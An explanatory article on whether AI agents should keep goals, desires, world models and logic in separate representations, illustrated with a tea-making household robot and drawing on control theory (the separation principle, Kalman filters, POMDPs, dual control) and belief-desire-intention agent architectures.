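# Separate representations for goals, desires, world models and logic in AI agents

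## What goals, desires, world models and logic are, and what keeping them separate means

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model with access to tools. To act sensibly, it needs some information about the world, some representation of what it is trying to achieve, and a way to use both to choose an action. Engineers can build these as separate parts, or they can train one large neural network to turn observations into actions without specifying which parts of it represent facts and which represent goals. Both kinds of agent exist, and researchers disagree about which is better.

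A channel is a representation inside an agent that carries one kind of content, such as facts or goals, and that somebody can read or change without changing the other channels. This separation can mean several things, which the example of a household robot helps to distinguish. The robot has a camera, an arm and wheels, it works in a flat with a small kitchen, and its owner has just asked for a cup of tea with milk.

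### The parts of an agent that makes tea

The robot's world model predicts how things are and how they will respond to its actions. It represents the kettle as being on the counter even when the camera points the other way, and it predicts that pressing the switch will boil the water in about three minutes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term broadly as any learned representation of an environment that helps an agent understand, predict or decide, and notes that other writers apply it to anything from video generators to simulators. A belief is a single item in the world model, such as that the milk is in the fridge. Beliefs usually come in degrees, so the robot might give 80% to milk in the fridge and 20% to an empty carton. A belief state is a probability distribution over all the possible states of the world, given everything the robot has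 observed so far.

A desire is a lasting motivation to bring about an outcome. The robot may have a desire to do what its owner asks and another to keep the floor dry, and these can conflict with each other and with the facts. A goal is an outcome the robot has chosen to pursue, here a cup of milky tea on the desk. An intention is a plan the robot has committed to (fill the kettle, boil it, pour) and does not reconsider at every step. This vocabulary owes much to the philosopher Michael Bratman. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020), in *BDI Agent Architectures*, describe two steps that follow from it. The agent first chooses which of its possibly conflicting desires to pursue, then works out how. Programs in that tradition often treat goals and desires as the same thing. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*,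 give beliefs an informational role, desires a motivational one and intentions a deliberative one.

An objective is a function that scores outcomes, such as a reward function, utility function or cost function. Suppose the robot's objective gives ten points for delivered tea and subtracts four for a spill and one for every minute spent. The planner uses the world model to search for actions that score well on the objective. It compares the kettle with a saucepan on the hob. The world model predicts that the kettle will take three minutes with no spill, which scores 10 − 3 = 7 points. It predicts that the saucepan will take seven minutes with a one-in-four chance of a spill, which scores 10 − 7 − 1 = 2, so the planner picks the kettle. At night the owner adds an eight-point penalty for noise. The kettle's score drops to −1, and the planner picks the saucepan without any change to the world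 model.

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. Zhu writes it π(a | h, g), the probability of each action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. An agent can get its policy by running a planner at every step, or it can learn the rule directly from examples, without search.

A logic channel is a component that draws or checks inferences by their form. Suppose the robot has a rule that an empty kettle must stay off, and its camera shows an empty kettle. It concludes that the kettle must stay off. This inference has the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", which logicians call modus ponens, and it is valid whatever P and Q are about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that because the pattern depends only on form, engineers can build a machine that follows it. The logic channel doesn't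 store the fact that an empty kettle burns out, which belongs to the world model, or the judgment that a burnt-out kettle is bad, which belongs to the objective.

### Direction of fit

A fact and an aim can have the same content. "There is milk in the tea" may be something the robot believes or something it is trying to bring about. Philosophers call the difference direction of fit: a belief should change to match the world, while meeting a desire means changing the world to match it. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, quoted in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001). A man goes round the shops with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket (Thompson, *Intention*,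 1998).

When the robot opens the fridge and finds no milk, it should drop its belief that there was milk but keep its goal of making milky tea. It should then go to the neighbour's door or back to the owner with a question. If it treated its goal like a belief, it would stop wanting milk on seeing that there was none, and if it treated its belief like a goal, it would buy milk to make the belief true. The robot also needs both kinds of state at once. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) point out in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a single state cannot register where a person's hand is now and, at the same time, represent the wish to have that hand around a mug. A robot arm reaching for a mug likewise has to track where its gripper is while aiming for somewhere else.

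Turning the metaphor into a test is harder. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that when it looks to someone as though p is false, a belief in p tends to disappear, while a desire for p tends to survive and push that person to make p true. Sobel and Copp reply with counterexamples. An experienced driver who sees an apparent puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing. Taken strictly, the test implies that the driver never believed the road was dry and that the fan never wanted her team to win. One could repair the test by counting only perceptions that the person accepts as evidence, but accepting something as evidence is itself a belief, so the definition becomes circular. Sobel and Copp raise much the same objection to versions of the test based on how beliefs and desires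 ought to behave.

Telling goals from beliefs is harder for someone who receives a finished network than for the engineer who builds the robot, since she decides which memory the camera can overwrite. A state that stays the same whatever the camera shows might be a goal, but it might equally be a belief if the robot has learned to ignore the camera when the kettle steams.

### Five senses of "separate"

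Two channels can be separate in any of these senses:

1. Separate storage. The two contents lie in different places, such as two files, two networks or two regions of a brain.
2. Separate learning signals. Different kinds of feedback change them. A wrong prediction about the kettle corrects the world model, and the owner's praise or annoyance adjusts the desires.
3. A defined interface. The channels exchange only messages of a fixed kind. The planner sends the world model a series of actions and gets back a predicted kitchen, then sends the objective that predicted kitchen and gets back a number.
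4. Separate directions. Both contents share one network, but they occupy different directions in its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.
5. Separation in description only. An observer can predict the robot by crediting it with beliefs and desires, though no part of it corresponds to either.

The idea of a direction needs some explaining. One can treat a network's activations at a given moment as a point h in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a way of weighting the numbers. Suppose the weights b turn the activations into a reading b·h of how full the kettle is, and the weights w turn them into a reading w·h of how strongly the robot is after tea. If the two directions are perpendicular, then b·w = 0, and pushing the activations a distance α along w leaves the kettle reading where it was:

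b·(h + αw) = b·h + α(b·w) = b·h

Researchers look for such readings by training a probe, a small classifier that extracts one piece of information from the activations. A robot run by one network trained on one signal could pass this test but fail the tests of storage, learning signals and interface. Passing also guarantees less than the equation implies, because later layers of the network may mix the two readings again.

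The idea that beliefs and desires are separate only in our description of an agent fits a philosophical view called dispositionalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dispositionalists hold that having a belief or desire is just having certain dispositions, which in the simplest version are dispositions to behave. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held instead that a belief is a data structure inside the head that plays a particular computational role. A robot that looked up its next movement in a huge table of camera images could have beliefs and desires under the simplest version of dispositionalism, but it would lack the data structures that Fodor's view requires. Behaviour is also evidence only about beliefs and desires in combination. If the robot rolls past the fridge, it may believe that the milk has run out, or it may not want milk.

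Two parts of an agent can also be stored separately but learn from the same signal. Suppose a tea robot has one network for its world model and another for its desires, and engineers train both on the owner's approval. Training then reinforces whatever predictions lead to approval, so the world model may drift towards predicting fewer spills than actually happen. Byrnes (2026), in *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop*, thinks that the human brain stores beliefs and desires in different parts and updates them in different ways, which he calls a huge difference from language models. In his simplified picture, desires are a learned function that takes in a thought or plan from the belief side and returns a score. He concedes that reward can still affect the belief side indirectly, since the brain will repeat a plan more often if it turns up by chance and earns reward.

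*WorldAgen* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller with roughly the opposite profile. One shared network predicts both the next camera images and the next actions. A mask hides the task instruction from the image-predicting side, so its forecasts should not depend on the robot's task. The first stage of training adjusts the whole network using the sum of the action error and a weighted image error. Later, in an unfamiliar room, the robot moves about at random and learns from the image error alone, while the output that produces actions stays frozen. The learning signal is then specific to the world model, and the mask partly serves as an interface. Storage is still shared, because the updates go into the common network. This is deliberate, since what the robot learns about the room then also informs its actions. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that sets five tasks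 in a row, the average number completed rose slightly, from 3.87 to 3.93. By the definition of a channel, though, changing this world model also changes the policy.

Goals and facts can be stored together at one level of detail and separately at another. The household agent in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps one record of the state of its task, which has a field for the goal alongside the contents of cupboards and the agent's location. An order for a hot mug on the desk would fill in the goal field with an action (heat), an object type (mug), a destination (desk) and a count (one). A program could overwrite that field without changing the facts, even though both are in the same record.

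A file of goals may not contain all of a robot's priorities, either. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that, for humans and other animals, value lies partly in explicit representations and partly in how the mind divides up the possibilities. If a tea robot's world model distinguishes clean cups from dirty ones but has no category for cups of sentimental value, the world model has settled some of the robot's priorities outside the goal file.

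### The single-mechanism design

In a single-mechanism design, one trained model or one quantity carries facts, goals and reasoning together. A tea robot built this way takes in the camera image and the words "make tea" and puts out motor commands, with no separate component that holds the goal. In one version, model-free reinforcement learning, reward shapes the policy directly. According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum summary of an argument by the researcher Beren, the network searches for good actions once, during training, and never has to learn features of the kitchen that do not affect its reward. However, a policy that is excellent under one reward may do badly under another. Newer designs add prediction. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that the field traditionally trained the world model apart from the policy, while world-action models train one model on future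 states and actions jointly. *WAMJET* (2026) places these models in the overlap between policies and world models, and *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes relatives that need no standalone world model because the policy's own network does the forecasting. Zhu shows why this is possible. The joint probability of the next action and the next observation equals the policy's probability for the action multiplied by the world model's probability for the observation that follows. One learned distribution therefore contains both, and engineers may give the two factors separate networks or a shared one. Sharing can improve performance. When Wan and colleagues removed image prediction from their controller, its average on CALVIN fell from 3.87 tasks to 2.96.

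### Flexibility, transparency and control

An agent is flexible if it can take on a new goal without relearning the world. The test is to keep the world model fixed, change only the goal, and measure how well the agent does, or how much new experience it needs before it does well. Zhu's setup leaves the task out of the training examples for predicting the world, on the assumption that the world responds to an action in the same way whatever the agent is trying to do. This is surely true of kettles, but a model that learned about kettles by watching experts make tea might predict a full cup whenever a kettle tilts, because it has only seen them tilt over cups. That prediction is no help when the owner wants the plants watered, so a separate world model doesn't guarantee flexibility. *AnyGoal* (2026), a benchmark for world models, sets new goals that recombine familiar states and actions. These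 goals were difficult for a diverse set of models, even though the training data covered the states and actions separately.

An agent is transparent if people can tell what it wants by looking inside it before it acts. They need to examine whatever actually drives its behaviour. A stored instruction to make tea is poor evidence of what a robot wants if training also gave it other tendencies. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) reports that current language-model agents hold domain knowledge implicitly in their weights and reconstruct their picture of the task at every call. If this information were explicit, developers could inspect it. Identifying an agent's goals also requires some knowledge of its beliefs. If the tea robot heads for the bathroom, it may want something other than tea, or it may be wrong about where the kettle is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness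 in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity in a language model navigating a grid. It uses probes to decode the model's map of the grid from its activations, then evaluates the model's moves against both that map and the real layout.

Control means changing what the agent wants without changing the contents of its other channels at the moment of the edit. If the owner replaces tea with coffee, the robot should still expect the kettle on the counter and draw the same conclusions from the same premises. Its plans will change, and its beliefs will change later as it looks in different cupboards. The channels can still affect one another. In agent languages where a goal describes a state to bring about, de Silva and colleagues note that the agent drops the goal once it believes the state holds, so someone could end the errand without editing the robot's goals by convincing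 it that the tea is already on the desk. Where representations are entangled, an edit can spread much further. *World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that intervening on a single action in such models can cause widespread and unstructured changes in the internal state. The survey is discussing predictions of what would have happened otherwise, but editing a goal in the same kind of model could cause the same problem.

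An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the robot's desires sit in a separate network that nobody can interpret, engineers can still replace that network, which gives them crude control but no transparency. If a probe can read the robot's goal but every attempt to edit the goal also changes the robot's estimate of where the kettle is, engineers have transparency without control.

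## Estimating the world first and choosing second

Control theorists, who study how to steer machines using imperfect measurements, have shown that under certain conditions a robot with separate channels for facts and goals can perform as well as one whose parts were designed together. The robot first estimates the state of the world without regard to its goals, then chooses an action using only that estimate. This result is the separation principle. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes it as splitting a controller into an estimator, driven by data, and an actuator, driven by the estimate, "without loss of performance".

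In some problems the estimator only has to pass on a single best guess, but in general it has to pass on a probability distribution.

### When a best guess is enough

The best guess is enough in linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, where the world changes linearly, the cost is quadratic and the noise follows a bell curve:

xₜ₊₁ = Fxₜ + Guₜ + vₜ

yₜ = Hxₜ + wₜ

Here x is the true state, u the control, y the measurement, and v and w are noise. The controller tries to minimise the expected total of x′Qx + u′Ru, where Q sets the price of being in the wrong state and R the price of effort. A Kalman filter does the estimating. It predicts the state from its last estimate and the last control, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement:

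x̄ₜ = Fx̂ₜ₋₁ + Guₜ₋₁

x̂ₜ = x̄ₜ + Lₜ(yₜ − Hx̄ₜ)

The optimal control is the estimate multiplied by a gain K:

uₜ = −Kₜx̂ₜ, with Kₜ = (R + G′Pₜ₊₁G)⁻¹G′Pₜ₊₁F

The matrix P measures the future penalty from each state. We compute it backwards from the last step, using Pₜ = Q + F′Pₜ₊₁(F − GKₜ). The filter does not use the penalty weights Q and R, and the gain K does not depend on the sensor.

Suppose the tea robot has one move left before it reaches for the kettle. F, G and H all equal 1, and the robot's penalty is x² for ending up x metres from the counter plus u² for moving u metres. It predicts that it is 2.4 metres away, with a variance of 0.3. Its rangefinder, which has a variance of 0.1, reads 1.6 metres. The filter's weight is L = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, so the new estimate is 2.4 − 0.75 × (2.4 − 1.6) = 1.8 metres. The gain is K = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the robot rolls 0.9 metres. If the owner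 doubles the penalty on movement to save the battery, K falls to 1/3 and the robot rolls 0.6 metres, but its estimate stays at 1.8 metres. If the owner instead fits a cheaper rangefinder with a variance of 0.3, the estimate becomes 2.0 metres and K stays at 0.5. Slippery wheels would change G, which appears in both the filter and the gain, so the engineer would have to recompute both.

The robot's uncertainty does not affect its choice of move, because the expected loss from a move u is (x̂ + u)² + Σ + V + u², and neither Σ, the variance of the estimate, nor V, the variance of the noise, depends on u. The robot therefore does best to act as if its best guess were true, a property control theorists call certainty equivalence. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) treats this as a special case of separation. Under its definition, separation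 requires only that the control depend on the data through the estimate alone. Certainty equivalence also requires the controller to use the same rule it would use if it could see the state perfectly.

When the agent has more moves to make, the argument also requires that today's move leave tomorrow's uncertainty unchanged. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, say that early writers often assumed this without proving it. The control cancels out when you subtract the estimate from the true state. But a nonlinear control rule makes the measurements non-Gaussian, and a proof must show that such a rule can't extract extra information from them. This difficulty arises in continuous time, but in the usual discrete-time version the delay between measuring and acting removes it. Georgiou and Lindquist restrict their proof to feedback loops that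 have a unique solution for every possible path of the noise, and for those loops they extend the principle to noise with sudden jumps.

Engineers can also check the stability of the estimator and the controller separately. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), this design remains a standard baseline in robotics because each component has a clear mathematical and physical role. The same text warns that nonlinear dynamics, constraints, risk-sensitive objectives and sensing that depends on the control can each make estimation and control depend on each other again.

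Drone controllers, for example, commonly treat the estimated state as the truth, which works until the sensors degrade. Errors in the estimate then cause the controller to correct for movements that never happened. *Estimation-Aware Control on Quadrotor State Manifolds via Anisotropic Covariance Filtering* (2026) describes a controller that reacts less strongly in directions where the estimate is uncertain. In trials with severely degraded estimates, it cut drift from the intended path by 24%. The estimator and controller are still separate, but the estimator now has to provide the uncertainty of its estimate as well as the estimate itself.

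### When the agent needs a whole belief state

The more general setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought from operations research into AI. The world is in some hidden state s. After an action a it moves to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and the agent then receives an observation o with probability O(s′, a, o). The agent earns a reward R(s, a). One part of the agent, the state estimator, keeps a belief state b and updates it by Bayes' rule:

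b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The agent starts on one of the other three, which look alike, and gives each a probability of a third. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. If it doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, it gives 0.74 to the easternmost square, which means it probably started east of the goal, even though every square it has seen looks the same.

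The other part of the agent is the planner, which maps belief states to actions. It treats the belief state as though it were the state of the world and looks for the action with the highest value:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

The first sum is the reward the agent expects now. The second is the value of the belief states it may hold next, discounted by a factor γ.

Choosing from the belief state alone loses nothing compared with planning from everything the agent has ever seen and done. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two conditions under which a summary of the past is good enough. The summary must predict both the next reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. A belief state b meets the first condition because the expected reward is an average of R over b. It meets the second because b fixes the probability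 of each observation, and b, the action and the observation together fix the next belief state. Suppose one robot saw steam in the kitchen and another saw the owner carry the kettle there. If both end up with the same belief state, every plan has the same expected reward for both, and remembering their different histories would not improve either robot's choice.

If the owner changes the reward, the engineer replaces R and leaves the estimator alone. If the robot moves to a new flat, she replaces T and O and leaves the reward alone. The planner uses the model, so it has to run again in both cases, but nobody has to redesign it. However, *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) shows that equations of this kind also need the total return to break down into steps, each depending on something the agent keeps track of.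 A new reward can therefore require the robot to remember more. For example, if the owner offers a bonus for boiling the kettle only once a day, a robot that doesn't count boilings will have to start counting them.

### The kettle in one of two rooms

Suppose the kettle is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the study, and the robot has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Entering the right room earns 10 points, entering the wrong one loses 20, taking another reading loses 2, and leaving earns nothing. The first reading indicates the kitchen, so the robot raises its probability for the kitchen to 0.8. It has time for at most one more reading.

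Entering the kitchen now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If the robot looks again, the second reading agrees with the first with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The belief then rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, and the robot enters. If the readings disagree, the belief falls back to 0.5 and the robot leaves. Looking is therefore worth 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 − 2 = 3.6 points, slightly less than entering at once. If a wrong entry costs 100 points, perhaps because a baby is asleep in the other room, the order changes:

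| Choice at a belief of 0.8 | Wrong room costs 20 | Wrong room costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the kitchen | 4 | −12 |
| Look once more | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

The robot now looks again. The filter's probabilities don't depend on the penalty for a mistake. In both cases, the kitchen has a probability of 0.8 before the second look and about 0.94 if the second reading agrees. To choose well, the robot needs these probabilities and not just a best guess. The kitchen is the more likely room in both columns, so a robot that treated its best guess as certain would go straight in, and would lose 12 points on average when the penalty for a wrong entry is 100.

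The planner's decision also depends on how many looks remain. If there were no limit on looks, another look would be worth about 4.35 points even with the smaller penalty. The robot would then do better to keep looking until one room was ahead by two readings.

### Actions that change what the agent will know

The agent loses 2 points by looking, and the kettle stays where it is, so the only benefit of looking is information. Most actions change both the world and what the agent will find out. Control theorists call this the dual effect. Bar-Shalom and Tse take the term from Feldbaum in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (1976), and distinguish two responses to uncertainty. A cautious controller acts more gently because it is unsure what its action will do, while a probing controller acts partly to learn.

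Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a two-step problem in which a controller had to keep a number near zero without knowing how strongly its input would affect that number. In one of seven cases, the prior estimate of that strength was exactly zero. A certainty-equivalent controller, which treats its estimate as exact, applied no input, learned nothing and had an average penalty of 24.1. A controller that accounted for the value of learning applied an input of 2.4 and had an average penalty of 18.7, compared with 17.6 for the best first input found in the simulations. In the other six cases, caution mattered more than probing, and in one of them the probing controller did slightly worse than the certainty-equivalent one. The gain from planning to learn can be large, but an approximate method may not achieve it.

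For linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, certainty equivalence is optimal if there is no dual effect. In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse also claimed the converse, that there is no dual effect if certainty equivalence is optimal. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof and built a counterexample. Their sensor reports nothing at odd steps and only the sign of the state at even steps. The first input affects how much that sign will reveal, so there is a dual effect. But the remaining uncertainty adds least to the quadratic cost when that input is zero, which is also the input a certainty-equivalent controller would choose.

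The belief-state version of separation still holds under the dual effect because the planner looks ahead through belief states. The sum over observations in the equation for V(b) already covers everything the agent might learn from an action. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that their framework therefore needs no separate category for information-gathering actions.

Linear systems whose controls affect the quality of their measurements show the difference. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) shows that a Kalman filter still gives the correct mean and variance for such a system, and that a controller needs no other information. But the variance now depends on past controls, so feeding the mean into the usual gain is no longer optimal. *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations* (2026) reports that a planner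 using both the mean and the variance can outperform the usual design, and that its choices differ most when uncertainty is high. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) applies a similar method to help a self-driving car merge. The planner predicts how its planned moves will change its estimates about the other drivers, so it can choose a manoeuvre partly to learn from their reactions.

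Belief states can also be small. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) studies a controller that has to learn one unknown parameter and incurs a penalty for each input. Its record of measurements grows at every step, but two numbers summarise it completely.

### An optimal agent need not contain a belief state

According to the separation principle, an optimal agent can be built from an estimator and a planner. This doesn't imply that every optimal agent has these parts, let alone that training will produce them. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. The best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the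 tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. A machine that tracks only this difference can follow the policy perfectly. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the difference has to reach five.

Someone who knew how reliable the agent's hearing was could convert the lead into a probability, but the agent never computes one. It also has no separate objective that someone could edit. The required lead was calculated from both the reliability of listening and the penalty for meeting the tiger, so if either changes, someone has to recalculate it. A network trained to map observations to actions might learn the same kind of rule. Researchers have found structure resembling belief states inside some trained networks, but they needed experiments to show it was there.

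The theorem also assumes that the problem already has an objective, and shows that one can leave this objective out of the estimator. It doesn't establish what the objective should be, such as whether the robot should want tea. An agent's choices also don't reveal a unique division between beliefs and desires, because Rosas and colleagues show that one can trade probability against utility in the calculation without changing any choice.

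### Too little memory or computation

A robot that tracks twenty yes-or-no facts about a flat needs a probability for each of 1,048,576 combinations, unless it can exploit structure among them. Planning with such beliefs is harder still. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), finding an exact solution is PSPACE-hard over a fixed number of steps, so computer scientists expect it to be intractable in general. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case. Practical planners approximate, for example by considering only a sample of the belief states the agent might reach.

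Whether a smaller summary of the past is enough depends on the goal. The first of Sinha and Mahajan's two conditions is that the summary must be enough to predict the agent's reward. A full belief state meets this condition for any reward that depends on the tracked states and the agent's actions, but a smaller summary may meet it for one reward and fail for another.

A robot can carry only one fact in memory. In the hallway it sees which room holds the kettle and which holds the watering can, but it learns its errand only later. A completed errand earns 10 points, and entering the wrong room loses so many points that a robot without the relevant fact does best to leave and earn nothing. If the chance that the owner will ask for tea is q, remembering where the kettle is earns 10q points on average and remembering where the can is earns 10(1 − q), so the robot should remember whichever it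 is more likely to need. If watering the plants earns 30 points instead, the robot should remember where the can is even when the chance of tea is 70%, because 0.3 × 30 = 9 is more than 0.7 × 10 = 7. An engineer therefore cannot design this memory without knowing the objective, and if the objective changes after the robot has left the hallway, a new planner won't recover the fact the robot dropped.

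In this example the goal only affects which true fact the robot keeps, so some separation remains. But a goal can also affect what a stored item means. Suppose the robot's one bit of memory has to record whether it is safe to enter the kitchen. With a penalty of 20 points, entering beats leaving when the robot's belief in the kitchen is above 0.67. With a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to 0.91. The same bit should therefore stand for a different level of confidence in each case, and an engineer who reads it without knowing the penalty could misjudge what the robot believes.

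Sinha and Mahajan explain why problems like this are hard to solve. When an agent forgets things that matter, its earlier and later selves are like members of a team who cannot share everything they know, so the mathematics of decentralised control applies even though there is only one agent. Such an agent may need things that an agent with a full belief state never needs, such as random choice. In one of their examples, an agent sees nothing and remembers nothing, so any deterministic rule makes it repeat the same action forever. It does best by choosing at random between its two actions, taking one of them about 39% of the time. They also show that if a summary approximately predicts the reward and its own next value, one can bound how much the agent loses by relying on it.

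### Wrong models and other agents

The planner's reward for a belief state is the average reward under the agent's own probabilities, so the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states", as Kaelbling and colleagues put it. This is harmless in their framework because the estimator has a correct model, which makes those probabilities correct too. With a wrong model, the planner may favour actions whose results the estimator overrates. Suppose the kettle sensor is right only 60% of the time, but the figure in the robot's model is 80%. After one reading, the robot expects to gain 4 points by entering, but the true average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

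How much an error matters depends on the objective. If entering the wrong room did no harm, the robot should enter whether its sensor was right 60% or 80% of the time, so misjudging the sensor's accuracy would not matter. A model with the smallest average prediction error may still be wrong about something the robot's goals depend on, such as the kettle. An engineer who can't make the whole model accurate therefore has a reason to look at those goals before deciding which parts to improve.

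Other agents cause a different problem when they adapt to what the robot does. If a flatmate moves the kettle at random, or according to habits the robot can learn, the robot can treat her as part of the environment. But if she watches the robot and adapts, changing its reward can also change its environment. For example, the owner gives the robot a new goal, the robot behaves differently, and the flatmate responds by keeping the kettle somewhere else, which makes the robot's old model of where kettles are out of date.

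Separating estimation from choice can fail even when all the controllers share the same objective. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen described a two-step problem with linear dynamics, a quadratic objective and Gaussian noise, but with a different controller at each step. The first controller observes the state exactly, but the objective penalizes its adjustments. The second can adjust the state without penalty but observes it only through noise. Witsenhausen proved that some nonlinear rules beat every linear one. For instance, the first controller can push the state towards one of a few widely spaced values, so that the second can identify the value despite the noise. The first controller's adjustment then also carries information to the second, so an engineer can't design the second controller's estimator without knowing how the first controller will act.

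## Agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in separate data structures and runs a fixed program over all three. Bratman and his colleagues proposed it in the late 1980s for agents with limited time to think, which may still be planning when the moment to act has passed. An agent with unlimited computing power would not need stored intentions, because it could work out the best action for its current belief state at every step.

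### Why intention is a third attitude

In 1987 Bratman argued that an intention is neither a kind of desire nor a kind of belief. Suppose the tea robot has two clean mugs and likes them equally, so its desires don't settle which one to use. Once it intends to use the blue mug, it can stop comparing them and work out how to reach the shelf. A stronger desire for the blue mug would only be one more thing to weigh. Believing that it will do something isn't enough for an intention either. The robot believes that making tea will drain its battery, but it doesn't intend to drain it, because it doesn't plan how to do so and wouldn't try again if the battery stayed full.

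Intentions also save the agent from deciding everything afresh. *Proactive AI* (2026) summarises Bratman's view that plans are partial commitments that constrain later reasoning. If the robot intends to use the hob at six, it can ignore any other option that needs the hob then, and the owner can rely on finding the robot in the kitchen. This argument applies to agents that need a lot of time or computation to deliberate, or that have to coordinate with others, so it doesn't show that every agent needs a third store.

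In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed an alternative that defines intention through persistent goals (*Towards Responsible AI*, 2025). Roughly, a persistent goal is an outcome that the agent believes it has not reached, and that it will pursue until it believes the outcome is achieved or impossible. An engineer who accepts this definition could store an intention as a goal with a rule for dropping it. Other theorists treat intention as a kind of prediction.

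### From a request to a cup of tea

BDI programs repeat one cycle, which Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, divide into belief revision, option generation, filtering and action. With commitment and reconsideration written out as steps of their own, the tea robot's cycle goes like this:

1. Update beliefs. The camera shows a kettle on the counter, and the owner asks for tea. The robot adds both facts and removes older beliefs that contradict them.
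2. Generate options. From its beliefs and current intentions, it lists outcomes it could pursue, such as making tea or mopping the hall.
3. Filter. It discards options that it believes are impossible or that clash with its existing commitments, and adopts tea as a goal.
4. Commit. It picks a plan for making tea, which becomes an intention.
5. Execute. It carries out the next step of the plan.
6. Reconsider. It drops intentions that have succeeded or become impossible, then starts again.

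In most BDI systems, programmers write the plans in advance. AgentSpeak, a language that Anand Rao designed for such agents, gives each plan a triggering event, a set of conditions and a sequence of actions. The robot's library might contain these three plans:

```
+!tea : milk(fridge) <- !hot_water; brew; add_milk; deliver.
+!hot_water : works(kettle) <- fill(kettle); switch_on(kettle).
+!hot_water : broken(kettle) & free(hob) <- fill(saucepan); heat(saucepan).
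```

The first plan applies when the robot has the goal of making tea and believes there is milk in the fridge. Its first step, `!hot_water`, is a subgoal, and the robot chooses a plan for it only when it reaches that step. AgentSpeak doesn't specify how beliefs change. According to *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025), the Jason implementation adds a way for agents to update their beliefs from what they perceive.

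Suppose the robot fills the kettle and presses the switch, but nothing happens. It replaces the belief `works(kettle)` with `broken(kettle)` and keeps its goal. When it looks again for a way to get hot water, the third plan applies, so it heats a saucepan and carries on with the original tea plan. If the hob is in use, no plan applies, and the robot has to drop the tea or put it off until the hob is free.

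Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, explain why an agent needs a separate record of its goal. If a robot stored only plans, and the goal appeared only in the programmer's specification, the robot would have no record of what a plan was for if that plan failed for an unforeseen reason. An explicit goal also lets the robot accept new requests while running. In their scheme, an adopted goal starts out suspended and becomes active when the agent begins pursuing it. The agent can suspend it again for something more urgent, such as answering the doorbell, and drops it once it is achieved or impossible.

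A reader may still learn little about the outcome from a goal in the program. In AgentSpeak, a goal is often just a name that triggers plans. If the robot completes every step of the plan for `tea`, it counts the goal as achieved, even if the mug tipped over on the way. To prevent this, the engineer needs a goal that describes a state, such as a full mug on the desk, and a check that the robot believes this state holds.

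### Conflicting desires and consistent goals

The robot can desire both to serve tea promptly and to keep the flat quiet at night, even though the kettle is noisy. Agiollo and Omicini explain that an agent's desires may conflict, but the ones it actively pursues must be consistent. If all its desires had to be consistent, the robot would have to delete its desire for quiet whenever it boiled the kettle at night. Because it keeps that desire, it can still prefer the saucepan the next time the hob is free.

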